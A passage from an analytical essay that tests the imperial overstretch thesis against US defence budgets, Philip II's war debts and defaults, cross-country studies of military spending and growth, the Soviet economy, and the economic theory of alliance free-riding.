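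The fourth assumption, read as a claim about shares of income, therefore fails for the period of American dominance. Gilpin could reply that the capacity to pay depends on what voters will give up, and that rising expectations of welfare had reduced that capacity. This is reasonable, but it attributes the squeeze to consumption, which can strain a state with no foreign commitments at all. In *Power, Order, and Change in World Politics*, a volume that takes Gilpin's book as its starting point, Ikenberry notes that most contributors argue against a rigid cycle of rise and decline because economies and technologies do not simply repeat themselves. The falling cost of protection seems a good example of such a change.

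The assumption may still be true in some form, because a leader can spend a smaller share of its income by letting its lead shrink. According to SIPRI, American military spending rose by 11 percent in real terms between 2016 and 2025, while Chinese spending rose by 62 percent. To keep its 2016 ratio to Chinese spending, the United States would have had to spend about 4.5 percent of its GDP in 2025, compared with the 3.4 percent it spent in 2016. Keeping that lead would therefore have taken about a third more of American income. China's military spending stayed at 1.7 percent of its GDP, so the pressure came from its economic growth.

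This calculation relies on SIPRI's estimates of Chinese spending, and its dollar totals do not show what each country's money buys. It also leaves out allies such as Japan and Germany, which increased their spending by 61 percent and 118 percent, respectively, over the same years. And a smaller lead does not necessarily mean less security.

The American military burden may now be starting to rise. SIPRI attributes the 7.5 percent fall in American spending in 2025 mainly to a sharp cut in military aid, which it counts as spending by the donor. Nan Tian, who directs the institute's work on military spending, expects the fall to be short-lived, according to NE Herald. Congress has approved more than $1 trillion for 2026, and the president's budget proposal could raise that to $1.5 trillion in 2027. That would be nearly 5 percent of 2025 GDP, well above the recent burden but below that of 1987.

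The assumption may fit poor agrarian empires better than rich industrial states. The Global Military Spending Dataset, which Our World in Data publishes, compares military spending with GDP and with the GDP left after basic needs, set at $2 or $3 per person per day. Suppose income is $4 per person per day, basic needs take $3, and the military takes 5 percent of income, or 20 cents. That is a fifth of the income above subsistence. At an income of $100 a day, the same 5 percent is only about a twentieth. If the poorer state's military spending doubled to 10 percent of income, it would take two fifths of the income above subsistence. The dataset begins in 1816, so it can't be used to test the idea on Rome or Habsburg Spain.

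## War debt: Habsburg Spain and its royal bankruptcies

Historians of Habsburg Spain can use the crown's loan contracts and tax records, many of which survive in the royal archive at Simancas. Philip II, who reigned from 1556 to 1598, ruled Spain, the Low Countries, Milan, Naples, Sicily, Spanish America and, from 1580, Portugal. He was at war almost continuously, and he stopped paying his bankers four times. Scholars have long treated his reign as a prime example of overstretch.

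### How the crown paid for its wars

Castile, the dominant Spanish kingdom, paid most of the cost of the Habsburgs' wars. Drelichman (2013), in *European State Finance (1348 to 1700)*, puts military spending at more than 90 percent of the crown's expenditure. Most tax revenue was steady because cities and private tax collectors owed fixed yearly sums, but the cost of war could double within a decade. Drelichman and Voth (2010), in *The Sustainable Debts of Philip II*, found that each extra ducat of military spending lowered the crown's primary surplus (revenue minus all spending except interest on debt) by about 1.07 ducats in the same year. Tax revenue evidently did not rise with military spending, so the crown had to borrow.

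The crown raised quick money through asientos, short-term loan contracts with bankers who could deliver funds almost anywhere in Europe. In July 1595, for example, the brothers Pedro and Francisco de Maluenda agreed to deliver 349,464 ducats in Lisbon in thirteen payments over a year. *Serial defaults, serial profits* (Drelichman and Voth, 2011) reconstructs the schedule month by month. The king would start repaying in October, while the brothers were still delivering money, and would finish a year later, having paid 379,920 ducats. On that schedule, the brothers would never have more than about 171,000 ducats at risk, less than half the total they agreed to deliver, and would earn about 30,000.

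The crown borrowed long term by selling juros, bonds that paid a fixed yearly income from a named tax, such as the sales tax of Seville. The usual rate was 7.14 percent, so 14,000 maravedís bought an income of 1,000 a year. Cities collected many of these taxes and paid the bondholders directly, so the king could not easily divert the money.

The supply of juros was limited. The Cortes, an assembly of representatives from eighteen cities, had to approve the main sales and direct taxes, and normally only revenue it classed as "ordinary" could back juros. Ordinary revenue made up about 55 percent of the total between 1555 and 1596.

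The Cortes did not control American silver. The crown took a fifth of the silver that reached Seville, and by 1596 this supplied a quarter of its revenue. But disease among the miners and Caribbean weather could disrupt shipments, and in some years no fleet sailed. Philip therefore borrowed against future fleets through short-term loans called asientos, and later converted many of them into long-term bonds called juros. If the Cortes refused new taxes, he could not issue enough juros, but the asientos still fell due.

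### The four defaults

The defaults of 1557 and 1560 affected loans that Philip's father, Charles V, had taken from the Fuggers and Welsers, two German banking families. The systematic record of contracts at Simancas begins only in 1566, so Drelichman and Voth could not calculate what these lenders lost. The settlement gave the two families control of crown lands and of the mercury mines at Almadén. Genoese bankers then took over most of the lending.

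By 1575 Philip was fighting both the Ottomans and the Dutch rebels, and silver shipments had been poor for three years. He asked the Cortes to triple the main sales tax. The cities resisted, and agreed to double it only when he was about to default. He defaulted again in 1596, after he had failed to invade England, paid to rebuild the fleet and gone a year in which the treasure fleets did not sail.

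| Default | Loans affected | Compared with yearly revenue | What lenders recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1557 and 1560 | German loans, total unknown | Unknown | Crown lands and monopolies |
| 1575 | 14.6 million ducats | About two years | 62% on average |
| 1596 | 7 million ducats | About two thirds of a year | 80% |

Asientos were only about a quarter of the crown's debt in 1575 and less than a tenth in 1596. Philip kept paying his long-term bonds, called juros, except those that bankers held as collateral. Lenders lost about 5.5 million ducats in 1575, roughly a tenth of the crown's total debt.

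Short-term lending also remained profitable. Drelichman's figures put the average asiento's promised return at 19.7 percent and its actual return, after losses from default, at 15.5 percent. The Genoese bankers had sold most of their risk to smaller investors, and in 1575 only four families had more than 100,000 ducats of their own capital at stake.

Scholars disagree about why Philip settled. Conklin's *The theory of sovereign debt and Spain under Philip II* emphasises the bankers' embargo on transfers to the Army of Flanders, which was fighting the Dutch. Drelichman and Voth's *Lending to the Borrower from Hell* (2008) found no evidence that this embargo was ever effective. They argue that the Genoese acted together and deterred everyone else from lending until the king had settled with them. In both accounts, a king at war could not go without credit for long.

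### Was Philip II insolvent?

In the traditional reading, the defaults showed that Spain could not pay for its ambitions. The historian Fernand Braudel argued that Castile could build up such debts only because its bankers were irrational, though the returns on asientos are evidence against this. I. A. A. Thompson described "an unbridgeable gap between unavoidable expenditure and disposable income". Kennedy presented Habsburg Spain as financially and militarily overstretched.

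Drelichman and Voth reconstructed the crown's yearly accounts for 1566–1596 to check this. They read every clause of 416 asientos and separated new loans from transfers of money, which earlier historians had partly counted as debt. They took revenue from earlier archival research and military spending from histories of individual campaigns. Figures for interest on juros survive for only a few years, so they interpolated the rest. No systematic record of non-military spending exists, so they calculated the amount that would make the yearly deficits add up to the known rise in debt. This was 18.7 million ducats over the whole period, compared with 146.2 million for the military.

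With this method, any error in the other figures carries over into the estimate of non-military spending. The debt series was also built to match the known total for 1596, so that match does not confirm the series. But a serious error would probably have made the estimate of non-military spending implausible, and the estimate is reasonable for a government that did so little at home.

| Yearly average, million ducats | 1566–74 | 1575–84 | 1585–96 |
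|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 5.17 | 7.88 | 9.60 |
| Military spending | 3.40 | 3.04 | 6.95 |
| Other spending | 0.54 | 0.59 | 0.66 |
| Primary surplus | 1.24 | 4.25 | 1.99 |
| Debt service | 3.12 | 3.47 | 4.70 |
| Budget balance | −1.89 | 0.78 | −2.71 |
| Outstanding debt | 30.35 | 37.37 | 54.07 |

Between the first and last periods, debt rose by 78 percent and revenue by 86 percent. Philip II ran a primary surplus in all but three years. Drelichman and Voth conclude that he was solvent, because his expected future income covered his debts, but that he sometimes lacked the cash to make payments on time. In the first and last periods, however, the primary surplus covered less than half of debt service, and he had to borrow the rest.

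Whether a state can go on like this depends on how fast its debt grows compared with its income. In Drelichman and Voth (2008), in *Debt Sustainability in Historical Perspective*, the test is a formula that the International Monetary Fund uses for modern states:

$$D^* = \frac{PS}{r-g}$$

where $D^*$ is the highest sustainable debt and $PS$ the primary surplus, both as shares of GDP, $r$ is the interest rate and $g$ the growth rate of GDP. For Spain the primary surplus averaged 2.4 percent of GDP, the interest rate 9 percent and growth 3 percent, which gives a limit of 40 percent of GDP. At that level, interest costs 3.6 percent of GDP. The surplus pays 2.4 of this and the state borrows the other 1.2, so the debt grows by 3 percent, exactly as fast as the economy. Actual debt averaged 42 percent of GDP, only just over the limit.

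Drelichman and Voth's result depends heavily on the growth rate. With an alternative GDP series, in which the economy grew more slowly than they assumed, at only 1.2 percent a year, Philip's debt limit falls to 36 percent of GDP and his actual debt rises to 47 percent, well over the limit. The size of the economy matters less. Estimates for Castile differ by more than 200 percent between their upper and lower bounds, but this has little effect on the comparison between debt and limit, because a larger GDP figure lowers the debt and the primary surplus, as shares of GDP, in the same proportion.

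In their 2010 article, Drelichman and Voth measured debt against revenue rather than GDP. Over the whole period, the crown owed 5.5 times its yearly revenue, compared with a sustainable level of 5.2. This measure is also problematic because revenue grew partly through higher tax rates, and a government cannot keep doubling its sales tax indefinitely. Drelichman and Voth reply that taxes were still low by the standards of later powers, and report that their conclusion holds when they use the best available GDP estimates.

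The averages also hide large swings. In the first decade the crown owed 5.9 times its revenue but could sustain only 3.6 times. In the quieter second decade it owed 4.8 times and could have sustained 7.5. By the last period it owed 5.7 times and could sustain only 3.7. Drelichman and Voth's claim that the debts were "sustainable throughout" therefore seems too strong. Philip could afford his debts if expensive wars alternated with cheaper years, but not if every decade was like that of the Armada.

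Álvarez-Nogal and Chamley (2014), in *Debt policy under constraints*, reject both insolvency and a shortage of cash as explanations for the 1575 default. In their view, Philip stopped payments to cause a credit crisis that would pressure the cities into lifting the ceiling on juros. The working paper, *Debt policy under constraints between Philip II, the Cortes and Genoese bankers* (2012), argues that he could easily have avoided the crisis by asking for a moderate tax increase. This political explanation fits the timing of all the defaults, which came when interest on juros had reached the revenue the Cortes had assigned to it. But Philip needed the extra money because of his wars, so military spending is still part of the explanation.

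The suspension also did some lasting economic damage. It froze the credit market and interrupted Castile's trade fairs, which, according to Álvarez-Nogal and Chamley, never regained their earlier level of activity. This damage is closer than the defaults themselves to the kind of evidence that would support the overstretch thesis. The debt formula tests only whether a government can pay its creditors, and a crown could do that while ruining its economy with the taxes it raised to pay them.

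### Why Britain could owe more

Eighteenth-century Britain complicates the argument that debt caused Spain's decline. By the same test, the British government borrowed too much, yet it never defaulted, and historians have often praised its discipline.

| | Primary surplus (% of GDP) | Interest rate | Growth | Sustainable debt (% of GDP) | Actual debt (% of GDP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spain, 1560–1598 | 2.4 | 9% | 3% | 40 | 42 |
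| Spain, alternative GDP | 2.8 | 9% | 1.2% | 36 | 47 |
| Britain, 1698–1794 | 1.65 | 3.5% | 1.38% | 74 | 85 |

(The rounded British figures give a limit of 78 percent, slightly above the published 74, but still below actual debt.)

Britain's primary surplus was smaller than Spain's relative to GDP, and in war years Britain had none. Its government raised the surplus only slightly as debt grew, from 7 percent of GDP in 1700 to 7.8 percent in 1790, while debt rose from 28 to 116 percent. Britain could carry that debt because it borrowed at low interest rates. At Philip's rate of 9 percent, its primary surplus would have supported a debt of only 22 percent of GDP.

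A good record of repayment may have helped Britain borrow cheaply, but Drelichman and Voth think that legal restrictions on private lending mattered more. From 1714 private lenders could charge no more than 5 percent, and other rules limited the length of private loans. Savers had few alternatives to government bonds, so the government could pay them less than a free market would have required. The timing supports this explanation, since interest rates fell steeply only in the 1710s and 1720s, a quarter of a century after Parliament gained control over the crown's finances.

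Philip, they argue, could not do the same because he relied on foreign bankers. That is true of the asientos, the expensive loans that moved money quickly to distant armies, but not of most of his debt. According to Drelichman, juros averaged well over 80 percent of the total, and Castilian elites held the great bulk of them. If Philip had paid 7 percent on everything he owed, the limit would have been 60 percent of GDP instead of 40, well above his actual debt.

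British borrowing also effectively shut private borrowers out of the loan market whenever military spending surged, an effect that the public accounts do not show. Kennedy's fifth step, in which military spending displaces investment, therefore seems to describe Britain quite well during the century of its rise. The loss of investment must have been too small to stop Britain's growth, or other advantages made up for it.

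### The Dutch war and the seventeenth century

Particular military commitments support the overstretch thesis better than the total debt does. Between 1566 and 1596 the Army of Flanders cost the Castilian treasury 77.3 million ducats, more than half of all military spending and almost twice the rise in the crown's debt. Outfitting the Armada of 1588 cost about another ten million. Drelichman and Voth equate that sum with about two years' revenue, but by their own figures it was closer to one.

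They also estimate that if the Armada had succeeded and Spain had then defeated the Dutch, military costs would have fallen to their 1577–1586 level, and Philip would have ended his reign owing 39 million ducats instead of 66 million. They use this to argue that he made a reasonable bet and lost. Most contemporaries, including the bankers, thought Spain had a good chance of winning.

The calculation can equally be read as evidence for Kennedy. It implies that one unfinished war accounted for much of the crown's debt, and that Philip's finances depended on ending it. It also assumes that holding a conquered Holland would have been cheap, although the Dutch had been in revolt for two decades. A ruler fighting on several fronts has to win more of these bets than one who picks his wars, and has fewer resources left when he loses. Still, continuing to fight may have been reasonable in any single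 year.

The system broke down in the seventeenth century. From the 1610s the crown sometimes paid holders of juros half of what it owed them, and in some years nothing. It also issued debased coins, which caused rapid inflation and reduced the value of the payments it did make. Since bankers had relied on juros as collateral, asientos became riskier too. The Genoese considered giving up lending to the crown after the default of 1607, and did so after another in 1627. Spanish and Portuguese bankers replaced them, but sharply reduced their lending after the default of 1647.

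These later defaults look more like insolvency than Philip II's, because the crown was now failing to pay the safest part of its debt. It also began to damage its own sources of revenue by repeatedly confiscating private silver at Seville, which gave merchants more reason to smuggle, and illegal trade grew to a significant scale. But no accounts as complete as those for 1566–1596 support this judgement, and the sequence of events alone cannot show how much of the deterioration came from military spending.

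The political damage was more visible. The Count-Duke of Olivares, chief minister of Philip IV, wanted the other kingdoms to share Castile's burden, and in the 1620s he proposed a Union of Arms in which each would supply soldiers for the common defence. In 1640 Catalonia and Portugal revolted against his attempt to impose political and military unification, and Portugal permanently regained its independence.

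The loss of Portugal is probably the best Spanish example of overstretch in the strict sense, because it resulted from the crown asking more of its outer kingdoms to meet its commitments. It also fits Rader's condition for a stable empire, since higher demands made membership a worse bargain. But Portugal could break away unusually easily, because it had been a separate kingdom until 1580 and could return to an arrangement that people still remembered.

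### Silver as a rival explanation

Spain's economy might have fallen behind even with fewer wars. One possible reason is that American silver raised prices in Castile. If Castilian prices rose faster than prices abroad, Castilian manufacturers would have lost customers to foreign competitors, whatever the king spent the silver on. Prices in Castile rose by 53 percent between 1566 and 1600, about 1.3 percent a year, but prices were rising elsewhere in Europe too, so this figure alone does not show how much competitiveness Castile lost. Silver that the crown sent to pay troops in Flanders would also have raised Castilian prices less than silver spent at home.

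The silver that may have harmed Castile's producers also made Philip's debts look affordable. The inflation it brought partly benefited the treasury, because juros paid fixed sums and GDP in current prices grew faster. If that growth had been 1.3 percentage points lower, with the same interest rate and primary surplus, the sustainable debt would have been only 33 percent of GDP.

Drelichman gives more weight to the effect on institutions. Because the king controlled the silver, he could borrow for his wars without bargaining with the Cortes over every tax. English kings, who lacked such an income, had to concede power to Parliament. The Cortes came close to a similar gain in 1591, when it approved new excise taxes, the millones, on condition that it had some control over how the king spent the money. Within a decade the king had packed the supervising commission with his own supporters.

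Silver cannot fully explain the Cortes' weakness. About two decades before the discovery of the great mines at Potosí and Zacatecas, Charles V bribed or bullied its members into paying for his imperial ambitions, then crushed the revolt of the Castilian cities that followed. A king determined to fight abroad had reason to weaken the Cortes with or without silver. The institutional explanation therefore overlaps with the military one, though the damage to institutions could have lasted long after the wars ended.

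## Does military spending slow economic growth?

In Kennedy's fifth step, military spending displaces investment and slows growth. Testing this claim requires evidence of how fast an economy would have grown without the spending. Philip II's accounts show what his wars cost the treasury, but they don't provide that evidence for Castile. Since the 1970s, economists have looked for it mainly in statistics covering many countries. They have published well over 150 studies and still disagree about whether the effect is negative, positive or too small to detect.

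Theory allows more than one answer, but there are several ways military spending could slow growth. A government that buys more weapons may borrow the money, which leaves less for private investors, or raise taxes, which lowers the return on work and saving. It also hires engineers who could have designed civilian products. Poor countries import most of their advanced weapons, which uses up scarce foreign currency. *Military expenditure and economic growth* (Dunne and Tian, 2013) also describes a theory that the firms and officials who profit from military spending keep it high after the threat has gone.

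Military spending can also help growth. Military orders can put idle factories and workers to use. Armies build roads, train recruits and pay for research, and a country where people feel safe is a better place to invest. Extra demand helps only while there is spare capacity, so it could hardly make up for decades of lower investment. Research and security might, because their benefits can last longer.

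### Benoit's finding and the doubts about it

The economist Emile Benoit started the statistical debate in 1973 with the unexpected finding that, among 44 developing countries, those that spent more of their income on the military tended to grow faster. He accepted that armies take resources from civilian uses, but thought the jobs, training and infrastructure they provide more than made up for this.

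Later researchers reworked Benoit's test and mostly got different answers. *Military Expenditure and Economic Growth* (Alptekin and Levine, 2009) describes several of these attempts. Lim studied 54 countries from 1965 to 1973 and found a negative effect after allowing for foreign capital, which can pay for both weapons and investment and so make the two seem to go together. Faini and colleagues also found a negative effect in data on 69 countries from 1952 to 1970. Frederiksen and Looney divided Benoit's countries into two groups and, according to Dunne and Tian, found that military spending was associated with faster growth where resources were plentiful and slower growth where they were scarce.

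Deger's 1986 study of 50 developing countries is the most useful for the overstretch thesis because it separates military spending's direct effect on growth from its indirect effect through investment. She estimated equations for growth, investment and military spending together. The direct effect was positive, but military spending also lowered investment, and the resulting loss of growth was larger than the direct gain. If her estimates are right, a researcher who looks only at the direct effect will get the sign of the total effect wrong.

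### Why correlation misleads

States don't set their military budgets at random. A threatened state spends more, and the threat may itself frighten off investors. A state in the middle of an economic boom can also afford to spend more. Suppose that growth $g$ and the military burden $m$ both depend on economic conditions $E$ and on the level of threat $T$:

$$g = \alpha E - \beta T + \gamma m, \qquad m = \lambda E + \delta T$$

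Here $\gamma$ is the effect that researchers want to know, and the other coefficients are positive. If $\gamma$ is zero, and $E$ and $T$ vary independently, the covariance between military spending and growth is

$$\text{Cov}(m,g) = \alpha\lambda\,\text{Var}(E) - \beta\delta\,\text{Var}(T)$$

The correlation between military spending and growth is negative when threats vary a lot and positive when economic conditions vary a lot, even if military spending has no effect on growth. For example, a country might grow by 3 percent and spend 2 percent of GDP on its military in safe years, and grow by 2 percent and spend 4 percent in dangerous ones. Each extra point of military spending would appear to reduce growth by half a point, even if the danger caused the entire slowdown.

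Dunne and Tian warn that this problem makes the statistical results hard to interpret, and it affects one of their own main conclusions. They found that 53 percent of cross-country studies using mostly post-Cold War data reported a negative effect, compared with 38 percent of those using mostly Cold War data. They suggest that the more varied data after 1990 made a real effect easier to detect. But the end of the Cold War also greatly changed the threats countries faced, which would produce a negative correlation by itself. The difference could also easily have arisen by chance, since there were only 36 studies in one group and 60 in the other.

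Aziz and Asadullah (2016) tried to measure the threat directly in a study of 70 developing countries from 1990 to 2013. Military spending had a negative effect on growth in most of their estimates, but a positive one in countries exposed to internal conflict. An army that ends a civil war may well be worth more to the economy than it costs. It is much harder to say whether this applies to a leading power's garrisons abroad, where much of the extra safety goes to other countries.

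### Problems with the standard models

Much of the defence literature has used the Feder–Ram model, which divides the economy into a civilian and a military sector, to test whether growth in the military sector helps the civilian one. Dunne, Smith and Willenbockel (2005), in *Models of military expenditure and growth*, noticed that defence economists often found that military spending had significant effects on growth, while mainstream growth economists did not. They attributed the difference largely to this model, which mainstream economists do not use.

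Military output is part of GDP, so when it grows, GDP grows too. If the military sector makes up 5 percent of the economy and expands by 10 percent, GDP rises by 0.5 percent even if civilian output stays the same. Researchers have to separate this accounting effect from any gain in civilian production.

The more common growth regressions have a different problem because they control for investment, along with initial income, education and population growth. They therefore estimate how military spending affects growth when investment stays the same. But Kennedy and Gilpin both argue that military spending slows growth by reducing investment. These regressions could find no effect even if military spending were slowing growth in exactly this way.

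### What the reviews of the evidence find

Most statistical reviews compare studies by converting each result to a partial correlation, which measures how closely growth and military spending move together after allowing for the other variables in the study. The formula is

$$r = \frac{t}{\sqrt{t^2 + df}}$$

where $t$ is the estimate divided by its standard error and $df$ is roughly the number of observations minus the number of variables. A result with $t = -2$ and $df = 100$ gives a partial correlation of about −0.2.

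| Review | Evidence | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Alptekin and Levine | 169 estimates from 32 studies | Average of +0.056 or +0.066, depending on the weighting |
| Dunne and Tian | 168 studies, counted by result | 38% negative, 23% positive, 40% unclear |
| Yesilyurt and Yesilyurt | Larger sample than Alptekin and Levine's | Average close to zero |
| Simpartl | 405 estimates from 67 studies | Average between −0.107 and −0.052 |

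The reviews disagree partly because they counted different things. Dunne and Tian counted each study once, whatever the size of its effect, and included many types of model. They included 72 studies of single countries or small groups, 63 percent of which covered just five countries: the United States, Greece, Turkey, India and Pakistan. Alptekin and Levine averaged estimates, so papers that reported more estimates usually had more influence. Three papers by Landau supplied 52 of their 169 estimates, and the average in each paper was positive. Without those papers, the simple average would fall from about 0.07 to 0.03.

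Alptekin and Levine also had to leave out indirect effects. Deger concluded that military spending harms growth overall, but only her estimate of the direct effect was suitable, so her study enters their average at +0.330. Their positive result is therefore weak evidence against a theory about investment.

In *Military Expenditure and Economic Growth*, Simpartl (2024) combined their studies with newer ones and got a negative average. The newer studies alone averaged −0.147. He also found that data from the 1990s pushed estimates down, which he takes as evidence that countries gained economically from the easing of tensions. But as with Dunne and Tian's result, the fall in threat could have produced the same pattern even if spending less brought no gain.

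All these averages are small. A correlation of −0.07 accounts for about half of one percent of the variation in growth that the other variables leave unexplained. Simpartl uses a standard for growth research that treats correlations below 0.104 in absolute value as economically insignificant, and only one of his corrected estimates exceeds that threshold. Yesilyurt and Yesilyurt (2019), in *Meta-analysis, military expenditures and growth*, consider their results consistent with no effect. They suspect that researchers may have tried different specifications until they found a significant result.

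An average across countries could still hide harm at high levels of spending, where overstretch should appear. Stroup and Heckelman found that in 44 African and Latin American countries, a small military burden was associated with faster growth and a large one with slower growth. A study of the United States found a similar pattern, but another study found negative effects at both high and low levels of spending. Most countries in these samples spend little on their militaries and hold no empire, so even a reliable average might not apply to a hegemon that spends 10 percent of its income on defence.

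### Does military spending displace investment?

Smith and Dunne (2020), in *Military expenditure, investment and growth*, tested the investment channel using a large panel of countries from 1960 to 2014. They found no strong relation between military spending and either investment or growth. This is probably the most direct evidence against Kennedy's fifth step, but it does not refute it. Smith and Dunne stress the identification problems found throughout this literature, which could hide a real effect as well as create a false one.

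In *Guns and Butter*, Marzian and Trebesch identified 114 military spending booms in 20 countries between 1870 and 2022. Governments paid for wartime booms mainly with debt and for peacetime ones with a more even mix of debt and taxes. According to a press release carried by the German science news service idw, more than a decade after a build-up began, tax revenue was still 20 to 30 percent above its original level and top tax rates were about 15 percentage points higher.

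This supports the overstretch argument's claim that commitments leave a lasting fiscal burden, but it does not show that the burden slowed growth. Rearmament also does not explain all the extra revenue, since governments in this period built welfare states that they would have had to pay for anyway.

Europe's current rearmament has made the question urgent again. *Guns and Growth* (Ilzetzki, 2025) reviews research on the short-run and long-run effects of military build-ups and estimates that European GDP would rise by 0.9 to 1.5 percent if governments increased military spending from 2 to 3.5 percent of GDP and bought more high-tech weapons made in Europe. According to a Kiel Institute summary, Ilzetzki concludes that a well-run build-up can contain the costs and that Europe need not fear "economic disaster".

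By his estimate, rearmament would at best leave the civilian economy the same size. The extra military spending is itself 1.5 percent of GDP, so a 1.5 percent rise in GDP would just offset it. If GDP rises by only 0.9 percent, civilians have 0.6 percent of GDP less to consume and invest.

### Military research

The best argument for a long-run benefit is that military research can stimulate private research. Moretti, Steinwender and Van Reenen, in *The Intellectual Spoils of War?*, studied industries in rich countries and firms in France. Governments may fund industries that are already doing well, so the study used changes in defence research budgets, which governments set largely for military reasons. A 10 percent increase in publicly funded research led to about 5 percent more privately funded research in the same industry or firm, which suggests that military projects did not simply take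 engineers away from private laboratories.

Antolin-Diaz and Surico's *The Long-Run Effects of Government Spending* reaches a similar conclusion from 125 years of American data. Military spending raised output for a long time because it shifted public spending towards research, which later increased innovation and productivity. This is relevant to the overstretch thesis because the data cover most of the United States' rise and dominance as a leading power, though they cover only one country.

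Neither study shows that garrisons or weapons purchases help growth. Antolin-Diaz and Surico found that public research had lasting benefits even when it had nothing to do with war, so a government could presumably get the same benefits from a civilian programme, though it might lack the political support for one. Simpartl cites work suggesting that armed forces adopt civilian technology more than civilians adopt military technology, which would mean that some earlier studies overstated the spillovers to the civilian economy.

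### What a small effect adds up to

A partial correlation has no units, so it cannot be read as lost growth. To convert it, multiply by the ratio of the two variables' typical variation:

$$b = r \cdot \frac{s_g}{s_m}$$

where $b$ is the change in yearly growth for each extra percentage point of GDP spent on the military, and $s_g$ and $s_m$ are the standard deviations of growth and of the military burden after allowing for the other variables. Suppose that both are 2 percentage points, so that $b$ equals $r$. The table shows what happens to an economy that would otherwise grow by 2 percent a year if it spends an extra 3 percent of GDP on its military for 30 years. That is a little less than the difference between the American burden in 1987 and in 2025.

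| Partial correlation | Change in yearly growth (percentage points) | Output after 30 years |
|---|---|---|
| −0.107 (Simpartl, largest) | −0.32 | 9% lower |
| −0.052 (Simpartl, smallest) | −0.16 | 4.5% lower |
| 0 | 0 | Unchanged |
| +0.066 (Alptekin and Levine) | +0.20 | 6% higher |

If growth varied twice as much as assumed, the effects would roughly double. The calculation also treats the correlation as a causal effect, which it may not be.

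One study points to a much larger loss. In *Does Military Spending Matter for Long-run Growth?*, d'Agostino, Dunne and Pieroni (2017) looked for a long-run relationship between military spending and growth in a large panel of countries from 1970 to 2014. The Peace Science Digest's *The Effects of Military Spending on Economic Growth* summarises the result as a 9 percent decrease in economic growth over 20 years for a 1 percent increase in military spending. That wording is ambiguous. If it means that spending one extra percentage point of GDP on the military leaves output 9 percent lower after 20 years, annual growth is nearly half a percentage point lower, and output is 13 percent lower after 30 years. If it means that the growth rate falls by 9 percent, say from 2 percent to 1.82 percent, output is 5 percent lower after 30 years.

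These differences matter a great deal for a leading power. In the earlier example, country A spent 3.5 points more of its GDP on defence than country B, grew 2 points more slowly and lost its lead after about 20 years. If each point of spending lowers growth by 0.07 points, cutting A's burden to B's level would have delayed the loss by about three years. If each point lowers growth by nearly half a point, the same cut would have kept A ahead for more than a century. Most of the evidence favours an effect nearer 0.07, which would make military spending a minor cause of relative decline.

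### The Soviet Union

If military spending has damaged any modern economy, it should have damaged the Soviet Union's, because the Soviet military burden was so large. Its exact size is unknown. In 1976 the CIA roughly doubled its estimate, from 6–8 percent of national output to 11–13 percent, and its later estimates for the 1980s were around 15–17 percent. In 1989 the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev gave a figure of 77.3 billion roubles, which was nearly four times the published defence budget but only about 8 percent of output.

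The CIA raised its estimate of Soviet military spending in 1976 mostly because of new information about prices, not because it had discovered a much larger army. Soviet factories needed far more resources to make the same weapons than its analysts had thought. Part of the heavy military burden was therefore a result of economic inefficiency, and anyone relying on a simple correlation between the burden and slow growth would mistake that part for a cause.

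Easterly and Fischer's *The Soviet Economic Decline* (1995) found that Soviet growth from 1960 to 1989 was the worst in the world after allowing for investment and education. They thought defence spending had contributed, but only modestly. Their main explanation was that additional capital produced less and less, because Soviet industry was bad at replacing workers with machines. This is almost the opposite of Gilpin's investment squeeze, since the Soviet state kept investing heavily but got little growth in return.

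Timing also limits how much of a slowdown defence spending can explain, because a constantly high burden may keep growth low, but only a rising burden can make growth slow down. By Western estimates, Soviet growth fell from over 5 percent a year in the 1950s to about 2 percent in the early 1980s. If the defence burden rose by 4 percentage points, and each point cut annual growth by 0.07 points, the increase would account for about 0.3 points of that fall, or less than a tenth.

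The economic historian Robert Allen gave defence a larger role in *The Rise and Decline of the Soviet Economy* (2001). He argued that the Cold War slowed productivity growth by diverting research from civilian to military uses, though he also blamed wasteful investment and the end of surplus labour. His argument doesn't depend on total military spending, since a country can lose many of its best engineers to the military without a large change in spending. It is also consistent with the evidence that defence research encouraged private research in market economies, because Soviet civilian firms had little access to secret military technology and little reason to use it. Soviet military research could therefore divert resources from the civilian economy without benefiting it much.

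## Why the leading power pays more than its allies

Gilpin thought allies tend to leave the leading power to pay more than its share. If so, whatever harm military spending does to growth falls on the leader and largely spares its allies, who are also its commercial competitors. In 1966 the economists Mancur Olson and Richard Zeckhauser explained how this could happen without any bad faith. They began by asking why most of NATO's European members spent much smaller shares of their incomes on defence than the United States did, even though they were closer to the Soviet army and less able to defend themselves.

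### How the theory works

Olson and Zeckhauser (1966), in *An Economic Theory of Alliances*, treat an alliance's defence as a public good, a benefit that nobody can be excluded from and that one user's enjoyment does not reduce for others. Once NATO was defending West Germany and France, defending Belgium cost almost nothing extra, and Belgium was safer whether or not it paid. Belgium could therefore free ride, meaning it could enjoy the benefit while leaving others to pay for it.

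Suppose that $Q$ is the alliance's total forces, that each unit costs $c$, and that country $i$ values one more unit at $MB_i(Q)$, which falls as $Q$ grows. A country pays the full cost of any unit it buys but considers only its own benefit, so it stops buying when

$$MB_i(Q) = c$$

Every ally enjoys the same forces, so the value of another unit to the whole alliance is the sum of its value to each member. The best total for the alliance is therefore the one at which

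$$\sum_i MB_i(Q) = c$$

Each member stops buying defense when more would cost it more than the benefit it alone receives. Additional defense would also benefit its allies, and the members' combined benefit would still exceed the cost, so the alliance as a whole buys too little.

Suppose there are two countries, Big and Little. When Big has $Q$ units of defence, it values another at $20 - Q$. Little values it at half as much, and each unit costs 6. Alone, Big would buy 14 units and Little 8. In an alliance, where they share defence, Big still buys 14. Little then values a fifteenth unit at 3, so it buys nothing but still receives a third of the total benefit.

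| | Total forces | Big pays | Little pays | Big's net gain | Little's net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each decides for itself | 14 | 84 | 0 | 98 | 91 |
| All costs split two to one | 16 | 64 | 32 | 128 | 64 |
| Only the last two units split two to one | 16 | 92 | 4 | 100 | 92 |

Sixteen units would be best for the alliance. Little would refuse to share the whole cost, because it does better by free riding. But if the two countries split only the cost of the extra units, both gain. Olson and Zeckhauser recommended that each ally pay a fixed percentage of the cost of any additional units.

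They thought the imbalance would be less extreme in practice, because a country that receives free defence is in effect richer and may spend part of the gain on more defence. In a major war it may spend the whole gain on defence. Britain, for example, kept up its war effort from 1941 to 1944 while American forces grew.

Big cannot easily bargain Little into paying more. Once it signs a treaty, Big can no longer threaten to leave Little undefended, and it would lose more than Little if it withdrew its own forces. Even successful bargaining would bring only a small contribution from Little. Olson and Zeckhauser concluded that American attempts to persuade allies to pay "fair" shares would be ineffective and probably divisive, since the allies were following their national interests.

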